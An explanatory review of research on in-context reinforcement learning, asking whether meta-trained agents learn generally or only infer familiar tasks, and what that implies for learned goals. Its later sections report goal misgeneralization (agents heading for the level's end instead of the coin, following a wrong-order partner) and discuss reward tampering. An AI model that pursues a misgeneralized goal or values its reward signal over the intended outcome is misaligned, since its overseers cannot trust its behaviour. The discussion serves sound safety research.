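Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a decision-pretrained transformer on two kinds of maze in which every task looks different. One is an open 5 × 5 grid. The agent sees each cell as a list of ten random numbers, somewhat similar for neighbouring cells, and both the lists and the reward's location change from task to task. The other is a binary tree of junctions, where the agent can stay put, return to the parent junction or move to either child. Training trees included each branch with probability 0.9, and the test tree was complete, with seven layers and 127 junctions.

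The transformer received a record of exploration in a new maze and then had to reach the reward from a given starting place. In grid mazes, it scored close to the maximum once the record contained a single reward, and further rewards helped only a little. In tree mazes, it needed a few rewards to score that well. Fang and Rajan also trained Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action in each state, on the same records until it converged. It did considerably worse in both kinds of maze. They attribute the gap to priors the transformer learned in training.

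Two results show what those priors contain. When the recorded route to the reward was winding, the transformer took a shortcut in more than 60% of tests, compared with 2% for a chance policy. The shortcut often passed through cells that weren't in the record. The transformer also did better than ordinary Q-learning from tree junctions that the agent had visited only after its last reward, on the way out. Q-learning can't estimate the value of such a junction, because the record contains no move from there towards the reward. Fang and Rajan interpret this advantage as evidence that the transformer had learned that moves can be undone.

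The agent had never seen the ten-number codes of a test maze, so it must have built some kind of map from the record, and in that sense it learned the maze. Its assumption that space is open and moves are reversible came from training, where both were always true. That assumption would send the agent the wrong way in a grid with an unseen wall or a one-way door, but the tests don't include such a grid. The agent is learning within a family of tasks, and it learns quickly because the family is narrow.

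### DeepMind's agents and the role of varied training

Before these studies, the best-known evidence for broad adaptation came from DeepMind's 2021 XLand agents, which trained on a huge range of generated games in a simulated 3D world and could play some games they had not seen in training. A comment on the forum post *DeepMind generally capable agents emerge from open ended* pointed out that the simulated laws of physics never changed, so an agent could store them in its weights. It also noted that in some games the agent seemed to try vaguely relevant things at random until one worked, a strategy that can often succeed without any learning.

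In 2023, DeepMind presented the Adaptive Agent in a paper on adaptation at human timescales in an open-ended space of tasks. Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, cite it as one of the clearest demonstrations that training on varied tasks produces in-context learning, which they define as using experience in the context to handle new tasks "within that distribution". The Adaptive Agent was strong evidence that the RL² approach scales to rich worlds, but the new tasks it adapted to came from the same enormous family as its training tasks. These results leave open whether such an agent would adapt to tasks outside that family. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2023), in *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, list it alongside RL² and identify generalization as the difficulty these methods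 share.

Seth and colleagues built a grid world called Banyan to isolate the effect of variety in training. The agent picks up objects and combines or transforms them to make a goal object. It sees the whole grid and a description of the goal but not the recipe. A recipe might require joining A and B to make C, then joining C and D to make E. The researchers can separately vary the layout of the walls, the structure of the recipe and the objects used in it.

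They trained agents on one set of tasks, switched to a second set and measured the transfer gap:

$\Delta = S_{\text{start}}(\text{new set}) - S_{\text{end}}(\text{old set})$

where $S$ is the success rate. An agent that drops from 0.9 to 0.3 at the switch has a gap of −0.6. The second set held 10,000 unseen layouts or object assignments, or 256 unseen recipe shapes. With little variety in the first set, success fell sharply at the switch. As variety increased along any of the three lines, the gap shrank towards zero. It also shrank in a second domain, where a moving point pushes objects into a combining zone, but only from about −0.95 with one training task to about −0.5 with 1,000.

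A gap near zero means that the policy carries over, but it isn't evidence that the agent has learned from the new tasks, because the gap is measured at the very start. In-context learning is even less likely in Banyan because the rules for combining objects are the same in every task, so the weights can store them. Episodes also end at the first success or the first harmful combination, which leaves little chance to learn from a mistake within an episode. Seth and colleagues also found that agents that estimate future reward made smaller prediction errors on the first data from the new set when the first set had been more varied. This fits the same explanation, that the network has stored knowledge useful across the family.

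### When the weights keep changing

Seth and colleagues trained the Banyan agents on ten sets of tasks in a row without ever freezing their weights. Each set had $n$ layouts and $n$ recipe shapes, and they found that variety has a drawback. Success rates are averages over recipes of different depths.

| | 16 layouts and 16 shapes | 256 layouts and 256 shapes |
|---|---|---|
| End of the first set | 0.69 | 0.77 |
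| End of the tenth set | 0.94 | 0.81 |

The agents with moderate variety improved with each set, while those with the most variety started each new set about where they had left the previous one and then barely improved. Between these two settings, the final success rate fell steadily as variety rose. But the agents with the most variety kept improving on the tasks they had met first. Their success rate on the first set rose from 0.77 at the end of its phase to 0.93 after the tenth set, without further practice on it.

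Seth and colleagues conclude that training at high variety refines what all the sets share and neglects what is specific to each. They suggest that early experience biases what the network learns later. Several remedies failed to restore improvement: repeatedly reviving unused units in the network, continued practice on old tasks, a separate output layer for each set, larger networks and a transformer memory. The same trade-off appeared in Kinetix, a set of generated physics puzzles in which the agent must make a green object touch a blue one without touching a red one.

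The difference in set size may explain part of the decline, which would make it less worrying. With $n = 16$ a set contains 256 combinations of layout and deepest recipe, while with $n = 256$ it contains 65,536. An agent can practice 256 combinations repeatedly within one phase of training, so some of the 0.94 may come from memorization. Comparing the two agents' ability to learn would require giving both the same new tasks and the same amount of practice. Shared structure alone also doesn't easily explain the figures for the first set. It should help the first and tenth sets equally, but the agent ends with 0.93 on the first and 0.81 on the tenth. The agent may have retained something specific to the first set, or the first set may have been easier.

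Banyan provides indirect evidence on the dispute about frozen agents. It shows that how well a policy transfers can improve while how much the agent learns from new experience declines, or the reverse. Most tests of generalization report scores on new tasks, and a high score is therefore a poor measure of learning.

### New jobs for a robot arm

Polubarov and colleagues also tested Vintix on tasks it had not been trained on, using the same robot arm and pair of hands. Vintix mostly failed, and they conclude that it can't yet handle significantly new tasks. They describe one of the better and one of the worse results for each robot.

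| Unseen task | Robot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocking a door | Arm | 47% of the expert's score |
| Picking an object out of a bin | Arm | No better than random actions |
| Opening a door inwards | Two hands | 31% of the demonstrator's score, steady over episodes |
| Handling a kettle | Two hands | Worse than random actions |

The steady 31% looks like a transferred skill. The agent can do part of the task because it resembles one the agent knows, but performance doesn't improve with more episodes. The kettle result fits task inference better than simple incompetence, because an agent acting at random would sometimes do something useful by luck, while one that mistakes the task for another can be consistently wrong.

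The small number of training tasks is a likelier cause than a short memory. Polubarov and colleagues note that earlier work in toy settings used far more tasks than Vintix's 87, which is also well below most of the thresholds measured in supervised prediction, although those counts aren't directly comparable. Recordings of a demonstrator who already knows the job may also teach too little about how to find out what earns reward. A short memory is unlikely to be the reason because Vintix reads 8,192 steps, which is around 80 episodes with the robot arm at about 100 steps each, based on the dataset totals.

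### One environment in many disguises

Kirsch and colleagues tried to get variety without collecting more environments. They ran PPO and saved its behaviour at successive stages of training. They then disguised the recordings, using a trick that resembles the pixel scrambling in their earlier image experiments. For each artificial task $j$ they drew two random matrices and replaced every observation $s$ and action $a$ by

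$s' = \mathcal{S}_j\, s, \qquad a' = \mathcal{A}_j\, a$

The transformations left the rewards unchanged. If the robot's state is a position of 0.2 and a speed of −0.5, one transformation might swap the two numbers and flip a sign, giving (−0.5, −0.2), while another might replace them with their sum and difference, giving (−0.3, 0.7). A network trained on thousands of these transformations can't rely on the first number being a position, so it has to work out from the context what its inputs mean and what its outputs do.

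*Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents* reports that a transformer trained on the disguised recordings learned control problems absent from its training, in context and with frozen weights. The problems were Reacher (a two-jointed arm that must touch a target), Cartpole (a cart that balances a pole) and HalfCheetah (a running robot). They differ from the training tasks far more than a new goal in a familiar room would, because the sensors, actions and dynamics all change. Kirsch and colleagues presented these cross-environment tests as early results and left longer contexts and the dynamics of training to future work.

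Task inference is enough to explain performance on projected versions of the training environment. The agent could estimate the two projection matrices from the context, reverse their effect and run a stored policy. This can't explain performance on Cartpole after training on another robot, since no projection turns one into the other. Something else must carry over, perhaps a procedure that varies the response to each input and keeps the variations that coincide with more reward. Even a crude version may be enough for Cartpole, where simple rules can keep the pole up. It would still be a learning procedure that works outside the training distribution, but it might not work on a hard problem.

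Participants in an online forum argued about this result. One complained that studies of in-context reinforcement learning test agents on tasks that are too easy and too close to training. Another cited the agents of Kirsch and colleagues as a counterexample, because they learn control problems that differ greatly from the one they trained on. The participants then discussed how quickly the agents learn. In one comparison, the transformer was nearly optimal after about 40 episodes while PPO still performed poorly, so the transformer seemed to have found a faster learning algorithm than its teacher.

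The sceptics had a simpler explanation. Kirsch and colleagues built the training sequences by keeping one in every $g$ stages of PPO's training, so that each step in a sequence shows a larger improvement. With a gap of $g = 8$, the fortieth episode in a sequence comes from about the 320th in PPO's run, so a perfect imitator would reach PPO's 320-episode level in 40 episodes. On this reading, PPO ran for much longer than the part shown, and the transformer learned from the whole run. The defender accepted that this explanation was probably right for one of the comparisons but was less sure about another.

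The sceptics' explanation accounts for speed in a familiar environment, as it does for Algorithm Distillation when the recordings skip episodes, but not for learning in an unfamiliar one. A longer PPO run on one robot supplies better examples of how to control that robot and clearer examples of improvement, but it contains no information about a cart with a pole. If the cross-environment results hold up, they are evidence for the general-learning account whether or not the transformer learns faster than PPO. They still need to be tested on harder problems and compared with an untrained or shuffled model, to show how well an agent could do through luck and simple feedback.

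### Randomly generated worlds

*OmniRL* (2025) takes artificial variety further by generating the worlds themselves. According to *ICR-RL* (Schiff, Lindenbaum and Efroni, 2025), a generator produces a vast number of tasks with finitely many states, random rules for what each action does and random rewards. A transformer trains on interaction histories from many kinds of policy in these worlds. It then plays games it was not trained on from Gymnasium, a standard collection of test environments. These include Cliff (cross a grid without falling off an edge), Lake (cross a grid without falling into a hole), Pendulum (swing a weight upright) and games with more than one agent. *OmniRL* reports that the model generalizes to these games and outperforms earlier in-context methods.

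Cliff and Lake each have a small number of states, so both belong to the broadest family of tasks that the generator could cover, even though they look wholly new. Belonging to that family doesn't make a task likely to appear in training. In a Lake with 16 cells and four moves, the rules of movement have 64 entries, each naming one of the 16 cells. If the generator chose entries at random, it would produce a particular Lake about once in $16^{64}$, or $10^{77}$, attempts. A transformer could not have met that Lake or a near variant in training, so it can't be recalling one. A continuous task such as Pendulum presumably has to be divided into a finite set of positions and speeds before it fits the family.

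The exact Bayesian agent for such a generator would also do well on Lake. If every table of rules is about equally likely, its posterior depends only on counts of where each action led and what reward it gave, as the tally rule's does in bandits. Counting outcomes and planning with the resulting estimates is a standard reinforcement learning method, so inference over random worlds and general learning are much the same here. But an agent whose prior assumes no structure can't exploit regularities such as reversible moves in a grid or similarity between neighbouring cells. Fang and Rajan's transformer could, and it needed only one reward.

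*OmniRL* varied the number of training tasks and found that models that lean towards task identification solve familiar tasks from fewer samples but often fail to generalize. Training on more tasks shifts the balance towards general in-context learning. An evaluator who measured only speed on familiar tasks would therefore prefer an agent that often can't learn new ones.

### A learning loop outside the network

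An agent can also learn a new environment without any meta-training in reinforcement learning, if someone writes the learning procedure by hand. Schiff and colleagues did this with TabPFN, a transformer trained to predict a missing value in a small data table from the other rows. Its training data consisted of millions of synthetic tables and included no environments, actions or rewards.

Their procedure keeps a list of past states, actions and rewards in TabPFN's context and asks it to predict the total future reward of each action. The targets for these predictions improve in rounds:

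$y^{(k)} = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{k-1}(s', a')$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the next state, $Q_{k-1}$ the previous round's prediction and $\gamma$ a discount factor. Suppose the agent moves from state A to state B without reward and then earns 1, with $\gamma = 0.9$. After the first round the move from B has the value 1 and the move from A has 0. After the second, the move from A has 0.9, so credit has travelled one step back. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest prediction, explores at random with a probability that falls over time, and adds an episode to the context only if its return beats 95% of the earlier ones.

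On Cartpole, MountainCar (a weak car that must rock its way up a hill) and Acrobot (a two-part pendulum that must swing upwards), the TabPFN agent did about as well as the deep Q-network algorithm and better than two policy-gradient methods, PPO and TRPO. It performed poorly when rewards were rare, so Schiff and colleagues gave each environment an artificial, continuously varying reward that shows the agent whether it is getting closer to the goal. Without such a signal, an agent has to explore purposefully, which neither TabPFN nor the loop around it has learned to do.

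TabPFN is a clear case of amortized inference with a very broad prior over relationships in tables. Placed in a loop of a dozen lines of code, it learns new control tasks, although TabPFN itself only performs inference. Success in an unseen environment is therefore weaker evidence that an agent's weights contain a learned reinforcement learning algorithm. OmniRL and the agents of Kirsch and colleagues have no such loop outside the network, so the transformer must carry out the whole procedure itself.

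### Language models on unseen games

Researchers can train language models on some games and test them on quite different ones. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* does this with a method called ORBIT, which applies the RL² recipe to Qwen3, a family of openly available language models. The five training games are rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with a hidden bias, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and a version of Blackjack with an unknown deck. The test games are Maze, in which the model sees only its immediate surroundings, and Mastermind, in which it must find a hidden sequence from feedback on its guesses.

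In ORBIT, the model plays each task three times in a row and keeps the whole transcript in its context. Its reward is the number of episodes in which it succeeds, from 0 to 3. As in RL², this makes early exploration worthwhile. As a control, ORBIT trains the same model on the same games with a reward for single episodes.

Success rates in the third episode, for the model with 8 billion parameters on 256 instances of each game, were as follows.

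| Test game | Before training | Single-episode training | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Mastermind | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.59 |

ORBIT's success rate rose from each episode to the next in both games, with no change to the weights, while the control levelled off or got worse. By the standard used throughout, ORBIT learned in the test tasks. Training across episodes accounts for more of the improvement in Mastermind than in Maze. In Maze, single-episode training gives 0.23 of the 0.33 gain, and the remaining 0.10 is only a little more than two standard errors if each of the 256 mazes counts as an independent trial. In Mastermind, single-episode training doesn't help at all, and ORBIT adds 0.32.

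The stronger evidence for learning across episodes comes from Mastermind, the test game most like a training game. In both Mastermind and Wordle, which was used in training, the player proposes a sequence and uses feedback on which parts are right to narrow down the possibilities. The benefit is smaller in Maze, which doesn't closely resemble any of the five training games. After failing the first episode in a maze, the untrained model visited 1.64 new places in the second, the control 4.11 and ORBIT 4.69, so most of the increase in exploration came from training on games in general.

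### Does knowledge from text explain the gain?

The untrained model had been exposed to the same text as ORBIT and succeeded about a quarter of the time, so text alone doesn't produce the result. The control had the same text and games as ORBIT but wasn't rewarded for improving across episodes. In Mastermind, that reward accounted for nearly all of ORBIT's advantage.

Knowledge the model gained from text still probably explains why so little training was enough. ORBIT trained for 100 updates with 64 recorded attempts in each, or 6,400 attempts. Wang and colleagues needed 20,000 rounds to teach a small network a two-armed bandit from scratch. It seems unlikely that 6,400 attempts would build a procedure for learning arbitrary games, but they could well teach a model to use abilities it already has, such as drawing conclusions from feedback, consulting its own transcript and not repeating a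 move that failed. In one sample maze, the model summarises its two failed routes in words and then picks another, a strategy described in many texts.

The prompts also state that the model is solving the same task over several episodes, and in the mazes they give the goal and list the open directions. An RL² agent has to infer its task from rewards alone, whereas for ORBIT the reward only confirms success at a goal that the prompt has already described.

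Mastermind is hard to assign to either account. An ideal player lists every possible sequence and crosses out those that contradict the feedback. This is Bayesian inference, but the list of possibilities comes from the rules in the prompt, and no game of Mastermind was in the meta-training distribution. The agent infers which task it faces, which fits the task-inference account, but it builds the set of possible tasks from the prompt. The same behaviour also fits the general-learning account, because it improves results on tasks outside the meta-training distribution.

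A comment on the forum post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* notes that a longer context doesn't help an agent if the truth lies far outside its space of hypotheses. ORBIT's test games don't probe this limit, because the right answer in each is one of a modest number of sequences or maps that the model can imagine from the rules. A better test would be a game whose rules contradict what the model has read, such as Mastermind with the meaning of the feedback secretly reversed. Knowledge from text would mislead the model at first, and any recovery over later episodes would have to come from experience. Another option is to repeat the training with a network that has read no text and see whether what it learns from five games still carries over to Maze.

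ORBIT also trained models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Larger models gained most in the third episode, and the largest sometimes did worse in the first, as would be expected if it used that episode to explore. Averaged over both games, the 14-billion-parameter model matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort. However, this size comparison used the checkpoint with the best third-episode success, which raises the reported scores somewhat.

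Three episodes are also very few, a limit set by the model's context of 32,768 tokens. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* names longer runs and more training games as the next steps. Three episodes are enough to show that a model improves, but not whether it would eventually master the game or stop improving early, as the odds rule does when it settles on the wrong arm.

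## What does each account imply about learned goal-seeking?

Neither account settles whether a meta-trained agent has goals of its own, because how widely an agent can learn is separate from how firmly it holds to a goal. An agent that only recognises its training tasks can still competently pursue a goal from one of them in a situation where that goal is inappropriate. An agent with a general learning procedure may have no lasting goal and just follow whatever reward signal it receives.

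People use the word "goal" in two senses. In the strong sense, the agent internally represents an outcome and picks actions for their expected effect on it. In the weak sense, the agent's behaviour only needs to bring the outcome about reliably, as a plant turns towards light. Purely behavioural tests provide direct evidence about goals in the weak sense.

### Two arguments

The argument for goals starts from general learning:

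1. With its weights frozen, the agent improves on tasks unlike its training tasks, so it runs a general learning procedure.
2. A procedure that learns which actions are good needs a standard of what counts as good, and that standard is a represented objective.
3. The agent chooses actions because they score well by that standard.
4. The standard stays the same when the situation changes, so the agent keeps pursuing the same goal outside training.

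The argument against goals starts from task inference:

1. The agent only works out which training task it faces.
2. Training stored a suitable response for each of those tasks, and the agent carries out the one that fits.
3. Carrying out a stored response involves no comparison of outcomes.
4. The agent therefore has no goal of its own, and on an unfamiliar task it either repeats an old response or fails.

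*Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the first step in the argument for learned goal-seeking. It notes that agents with frozen weights get better at test tasks that can differ considerably from their training tasks, and concludes that a reinforcement learning process in the forward pass seems to be the only plausible explanation. However, the evidence on unfamiliar tasks is more mixed than this suggests, and inference over a wide enough prior also produces improvement with frozen weights.

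The argument against goals also has an early weakness, because an agent can infer the task without retrieving a stored response. In the 9 × 9 Dark Room, a table of responses would need an entry for each of 81 positions under each of 81 goals, or 6,561 entries. A network can instead use one rule that compares the agent's position with the target's, and the decision-pretrained transformer must have used something like this rule to reach held-out goals. The task in this game is defined by the goal's location, so an agent that infers the task and then walks to the goal represents a target, at least until the task ends.

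### Optimizers inside the network

Evan Hubinger and colleagues supplied the usual vocabulary for the argument for learned goals in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call the training algorithm the base optimizer because it searches through possible weights for ones that do well on a training objective. The trained network usually doesn't optimize anything itself. An image classifier, for example, just computes a label. They call the network a mesa-optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Inner alignment is the problem of making that objective match the training objective.

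"Risks from Learned Optimization" judges that RL² and the agents of Wang and colleagues came closer to producing mesa-optimizers than any other machine learning research of the time, a weaker claim than that those networks were mesa-optimizers.

In 2020 this question set off a long argument on an online forum. One post described the improvement of meta-trained agents with frozen weights as a relatively clear example of mesa-optimization. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that it was close to zero evidence that the weights encode a search. The agent can't see which arm is good, so any good policy has to depend on past rewards, just as a network that plays Pong has to look at where the ball is. In Bayesian terms,

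$\frac{P(\text{search} \mid \text{adapts})}{P(\text{no search} \mid \text{adapts})} = \frac{P(\text{adapts} \mid \text{search})}{P(\text{adapts} \mid \text{no search})} \times \frac{P(\text{search})}{P(\text{no search})}$

A well-trained network adapts in a bandit whether or not it searches, so the first factor on the right is about 1 and the odds barely change. Shah did not object to saying that the network had learned a learning algorithm, only to treating this as news, since basic theory predicts it. Another commenter, Nevan Wichers, gave an example of a rule that would adapt without search by usually picking the option with the best rewards over the last ten steps and otherwise picking at random.

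Hubinger explained that the adaptation has to happen inside the network because the training algorithm can change the weights only after the agent has acted and received its reward. If good play depends on what happened earlier in the episode, the network itself has to keep track of it. He and Shah concluded that they were making the same point, and Hubinger agreed that the results were no new evidence for mesa-optimization. Another participant wasn't convinced by the explanation, because meta-training would probably still produce a network that adapts through its memory even if the training algorithm updated the weights after every step. This participant instead attributed the adaptation to the small size of gradient steps, which makes weights worse than memory at keeping a running count. Either explanation makes learning within the episode unsurprising, and neither implies that the network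 compares plans or represents an objective.

### Search, control and learning rules

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, distinguished searchers from controllers in a way that weakens the link between search and danger. A searcher generates candidate plans and scores them. A controller steers towards an outcome without comparing alternatives, as a thermostat does. Demski saw meta-trained agents as a serious counterexample to the idea that controllers are less worrying because they don't plan strategically with a model of the world. A network that runs a reinforcement learning algorithm can adapt to new situations and find clever behaviour even if it never searches.

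Demski also doubted whether the agents had really learned to learn. He gave the example of a weather predictor. If rain today makes rain tomorrow more likely, a predictor that uses this pattern gets better at forecasting a rainy spell after one rainy day, which looks like learning from one example. If the length, rhythm and causes of rainy spells all vary over time, a good predictor has to adapt in so many ways that it begins to resemble a general learning algorithm. Demski was inclined to think there is a real difference between locating a known task and learning a new one, but said he had no idea which of the two the reinforcement learning examples showed. He had first called them significant evidence that mesa-optimization is common, and later revised this to a small amount.

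Does a general learning rule at least need a standard of what is good? A crude one doesn't. Take the rule "stay with an arm after a win, switch after a loss". On a two-armed bandit with payoff rates $p_L$ and $p_R$, it pulls the right arm in the long run with frequency

$\frac{1 - p_L}{(1 - p_L) + (1 - p_R)}$

With rates of 0.6 and 0.8, the rule pulls the better arm two thirds of the time and averages a reward of 0.733 per pull, compared with 0.70 for random play. It beats random play on every two-armed bandit with unequal rates, yet it remembers only the last arm and the last result, and it never estimates or compares anything. The tally rule usually gets close to 0.8, which the first rule never does, and its comparison of the two arms' estimated rates is a simple represented objective. The inference from general learning to an objective is therefore more plausible for good learners than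 for poor ones.

Task inference can involve the same comparison. An agent using the odds rule could store "if left is probably good, pull left", or it could calculate each arm's expected payoff from the odds and pull the arm with the higher one, and it would make the same choices either way.

### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge gives names to these two ways of reaching the same choice in *deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization*. A direct optimizer works out the best answer for the situation in front of it, as a chess program does when it searches through possible moves. An amortized optimizer learns from many solved cases a function that maps a situation straight to an answer. In simplified notation,

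$a^* = \arg\max_a U(s,a) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \sum_{(s,\,a^*) \in D} L\big(a^*, f_\phi(s)\big)$

On the left, the agent compares the value $U$ of each action in the current situation $s$. On the right, the optimization happened during training, which chose weights $\phi$ so that the network $f_\phi$ reproduces good actions from a dataset $D$, with $L$ penalising mismatches. The right side describes DPT's training almost exactly, and Millidge also puts model-free reinforcement learning (learning from reward without planning) in the amortized group.

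The two-pull bandit with a known left arm shows how a direct optimizer could be distinguished from an amortized agent. When the left arm pays 0.55, the Bayes-optimal plan is to try the uncertain right arm first. An amortized agent could store this plan as three instructions: pull right, repeat after a win, and go left after a loss. Suppose the known rate is then changed to 0.60 and the agent can see this before it starts. Pulling left twice now earns 1.20 on average, while trying right first earns 0.50 + 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.60, or about 1.13. A direct optimizer would pull left from the start. An agent following the stored instructions would still try right first, unless its training had included a range of known rates.

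Millidge expects direct optimizers and amortized agents to differ in safety. With enough computation, a direct optimizer can behave in ways that have little to do with its past behaviour. An amortized agent is limited by how well its learned function generalises, so it should stay closer to what it did in training, and the main danger is misgeneralization. He also says that amortized agents act by repeating and generalising behaviour that earned reward in training, rather than by optimizing for reward. That fits a policy without memory better than it fits RL², because reward keeps changing an RL² network's behaviour after training. The network could, however, be using reward only as information about which task it is in.

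Amortized training might also produce direct optimizers, if the best way to compute the answer is to solve the problem on the spot. Millidge thought this would be hard within one forward pass, which has a fixed length and no loops, but possible across several passes if each can leave information for the next. A recurrent network's hidden state and a language model's written reasoning can both carry this information. One commenter thought Millidge was too confident about what search requires, and pointed out that language models already imitate people who plan. Another replied that the models could do this without any search, using heuristics learned from a vast amount of training.

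Behaviour that looks like planning doesn't settle the matter either. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) notes that RL² behaves like an agent with a model of its environment, although it was trained with a model-free algorithm. In a common two-step test, option A usually leads to room 1 and option B usually leads to room 2. Suppose the agent picks A, lands in room 2 by the rare route, and finds a reward there. An agent that just repeats rewarded choices picks A again, while one that understands the layout picks B. But a network could choose correctly with four stored instructions, one for each combination of route (usual or rare) and outcome (reward or no reward).

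The same study found that the recurrent activity works as a belief state, a summary of what the agent has reason to believe about the hidden part of its situation. This belief isn't itself an objective. If tasks differ only in how slippery the floor is, the belief is about the floor, but if they differ in where the reward is, it is about what is worth reaching, and changing it would change what the agent pursues.

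Exploration can also look more purposeful than it is. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025), a meta-trained agent explored a three-armed bandit without an exploration bonus and got more reward than Thompson sampling. It didn't explore when its memory was too short. A second version, trained without credit for reward in later episodes, explored about as well. It chose more or less at random at first, then less randomly as it gained experience. An agent can therefore gather useful information even if its training never rewarded it for the later benefits.

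### The wrong goal, competently pursued

The conclusion that a task-inferring agent has no goal outside training conflicts with a well-documented kind of failure. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that keep their skills in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal, for instance by competently avoiding obstacles on the way to the wrong place. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recounts the best-known example, in which an agent was rewarded only for collecting a coin. In training the coin was reliably at the end of the level, and the agent learned to go there instead of to the coin. The reward was correct, but both goals fitted the training levels equally well.

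*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) separates goal misgeneralization from capability misgeneralization, in which the agent is simply incompetent in the new setting. Better training can reduce capability misgeneralization while making goal misgeneralization worse. Suppose an agent plans with one model that predicts what its actions do and another that estimates what is valuable, and the second wrongly assigns high value to keys that no longer open anything. While the agent predicts the effects of its actions poorly, it bumps into walls and collects few keys, but as those predictions improve, it collects more of the useless keys.

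An agent that infers tasks can fail in this way. A warehouse robot, for example, might be trained to take boxes to the loading bay when a light is on and to clear the bay when it is off. If the light is on by mistake, the robot infers the wrong job and fills a bay that should be empty. It may do this very well, steering around obstacles it has never met. The odds agent that settles on the wrong arm makes a similar mistake, though its task leaves almost no room for skill.

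The closest real case comes from an agent that learned within an episode by watching others. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order (DeepMind, 2022), and in training it could follow a partner that knew the order. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) reports a test in which an "anti-expert" visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following it and collecting negative reward, even though it could see the rewards it had received. The researchers hadn't set out to produce this behaviour, and according to an answer to the forum question *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?*, the example involved no coaxing.

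Both accounts can explain the sphere-following agent. On the task-inference account, its prior included no wrong partners, so no amount of negative reward could count as evidence of one. If 1% of training partners had been wrong, and a negative reward were 19 times as likely with a wrong partner as with a correct one, two negative rewards would have raised the probability of a wrong partner from 1% to about 78%. On the general-learning account, the agent has a real ability to learn a new route from a demonstration, and it uses that ability to pursue the goal of following its partner. *Goal Misgeneralization* defines the failure by behaviour and doesn't require an internally represented goal, so the example doesn't decide between the two accounts.

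### General learners and fixed goals

Breadth of learning and persistence of goals can combine in any way.

| | Follows the reward it currently observes | Keeps to a target from training |
|---|---|---|
| Learns only familiar tasks | Odds rule on its two bandits | Agent that runs to the end of each level of a familiar game |
| Learns many unfamiliar tasks | Tally rule on bandits with fixed rates | Agent that can map any new building but always heads for the top floor |

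The tally rule learns a wide range of bandits, but it pursues no goal that carries over from one bandit to the next. If wins are displayed as losses and losses as wins on the bandit with rates 0.6 and 0.8, the rule receives rewards at rates of 0.4 and 0.2 and usually settles on the left arm, which is the worse one. The only constant in its behaviour is how it responds to the number in its reward input.

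A constant goal of this kind could still be dangerous. If a third lever always displayed a 1 but delivered nothing, the tally rule would favour it after a few tries. It might never try it, though, because an untested lever starts at 0.5 and the right arm soon scores higher. A learner that explores more would probably find it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* treats reward tampering as a kind of goal misgeneralization, because the agent learned to value the signal when the designers wanted the outcome it was meant to track. The signal and the outcome always matched during meta-training, so training gave the agent no reason to prefer one over the other.

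The building-mapping agent poses a different risk, because new reward information doesn't redirect it and general learning makes it better at reaching its fixed target. The argument for learned goal-seeking depends on an agent like this one. But general learning explains only the agent's competence, so its persistence must come from something else, such as a target that never varied in training. Training in which the rewarded outcome changes from task to task makes this persistence less likely, because an agent with one fixed target would do badly on most of the tasks.

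### Removing or reversing the reward

An obvious experiment is to tamper with the reward input while keeping the weights frozen. The two simple rules on the training bandit, where the better arm yields 0.9 and the other 0.1, illustrate what this experiment can reveal.

| Change to the reward input | Odds rule | Tally rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | Keeps switching, earns 0.50 per pull | The same |
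| Wins and losses swapped from the start | Settles on the worse arm, earns 0.10 | The same |
| Swapped after 18 wins in 20 pulls of the better arm | Leaves that arm after about 20 more pulls | The same, if it has never tried the other arm |

On familiar tasks, these tests can't distinguish task inference from general learning. They can detect an agent with a fixed target, because its behavior wouldn't change.

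Several groups have removed reward from the input of agents built to adapt. The bandit agent of Wang and colleagues then performed at chance. *MAMBA* (2024) reports that its agent's return on a game of connected rooms fell from 156.2 to 11.5, as expected, because the agent could not tell the tasks apart without reward. In *Linear Representation Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Instant Adaptation* (2021), a small network uses recent experience to set the final layer of the policy for each task. Without rewards in its input, it did no better than random on tasks that differed in what they rewarded. These agents clearly use reward as information, but the results don't show that they want it.

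Fang and Rajan compared how their transformer represented the cells of a maze when the context contained real rewards and when all rewards were set to zero. In some mazes, real rewards moved the rewarded cell's representation further from those of the other cells. This separation might be how the network marks a target, but the effect was inconsistent, and they didn't test whether separating a different cell instead would redirect the agent.

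The closest thing to a reversal in a purpose-trained network came from a 2018 DeepMind simulation of a neuroscience experiment on dopamine, a brain chemical that signals whether a reward was better or worse than expected. In the experiment, blocking dopamine when an animal pressed a lever made it choose that lever less often, and boosting dopamine made it choose the lever more often, regardless of the food delivered. A meta-trained recurrent network with frozen weights showed similar shifts, so its preferences appear to have followed the dopamine signal more than the outcome.

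### Language models that improve without using the reward

The most thorough reversal experiment used language models without special training for in-context reinforcement learning. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) showed models their own earlier attempts at a task and asked for another attempt. The earlier attempts appeared with their true scores, with high and low scores swapped, with random scores, or with no scores. The tasks were two sets of programming problems, scored by the share of tests the program passed, and ScienceWorld, a text game about simple science experiments.

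The model did clearly better with earlier attempts and their true scores in its context than with no earlier attempts. Random or missing scores gave almost the same improvement, and swapping the scores reduced performance only slightly on the programming problems. On average, then, the model improved because it had attempts at the task in its context, and the scores hardly mattered. Attempts with their steps shuffled helped about as much as intact ones, but attempts at a different task helped much less.

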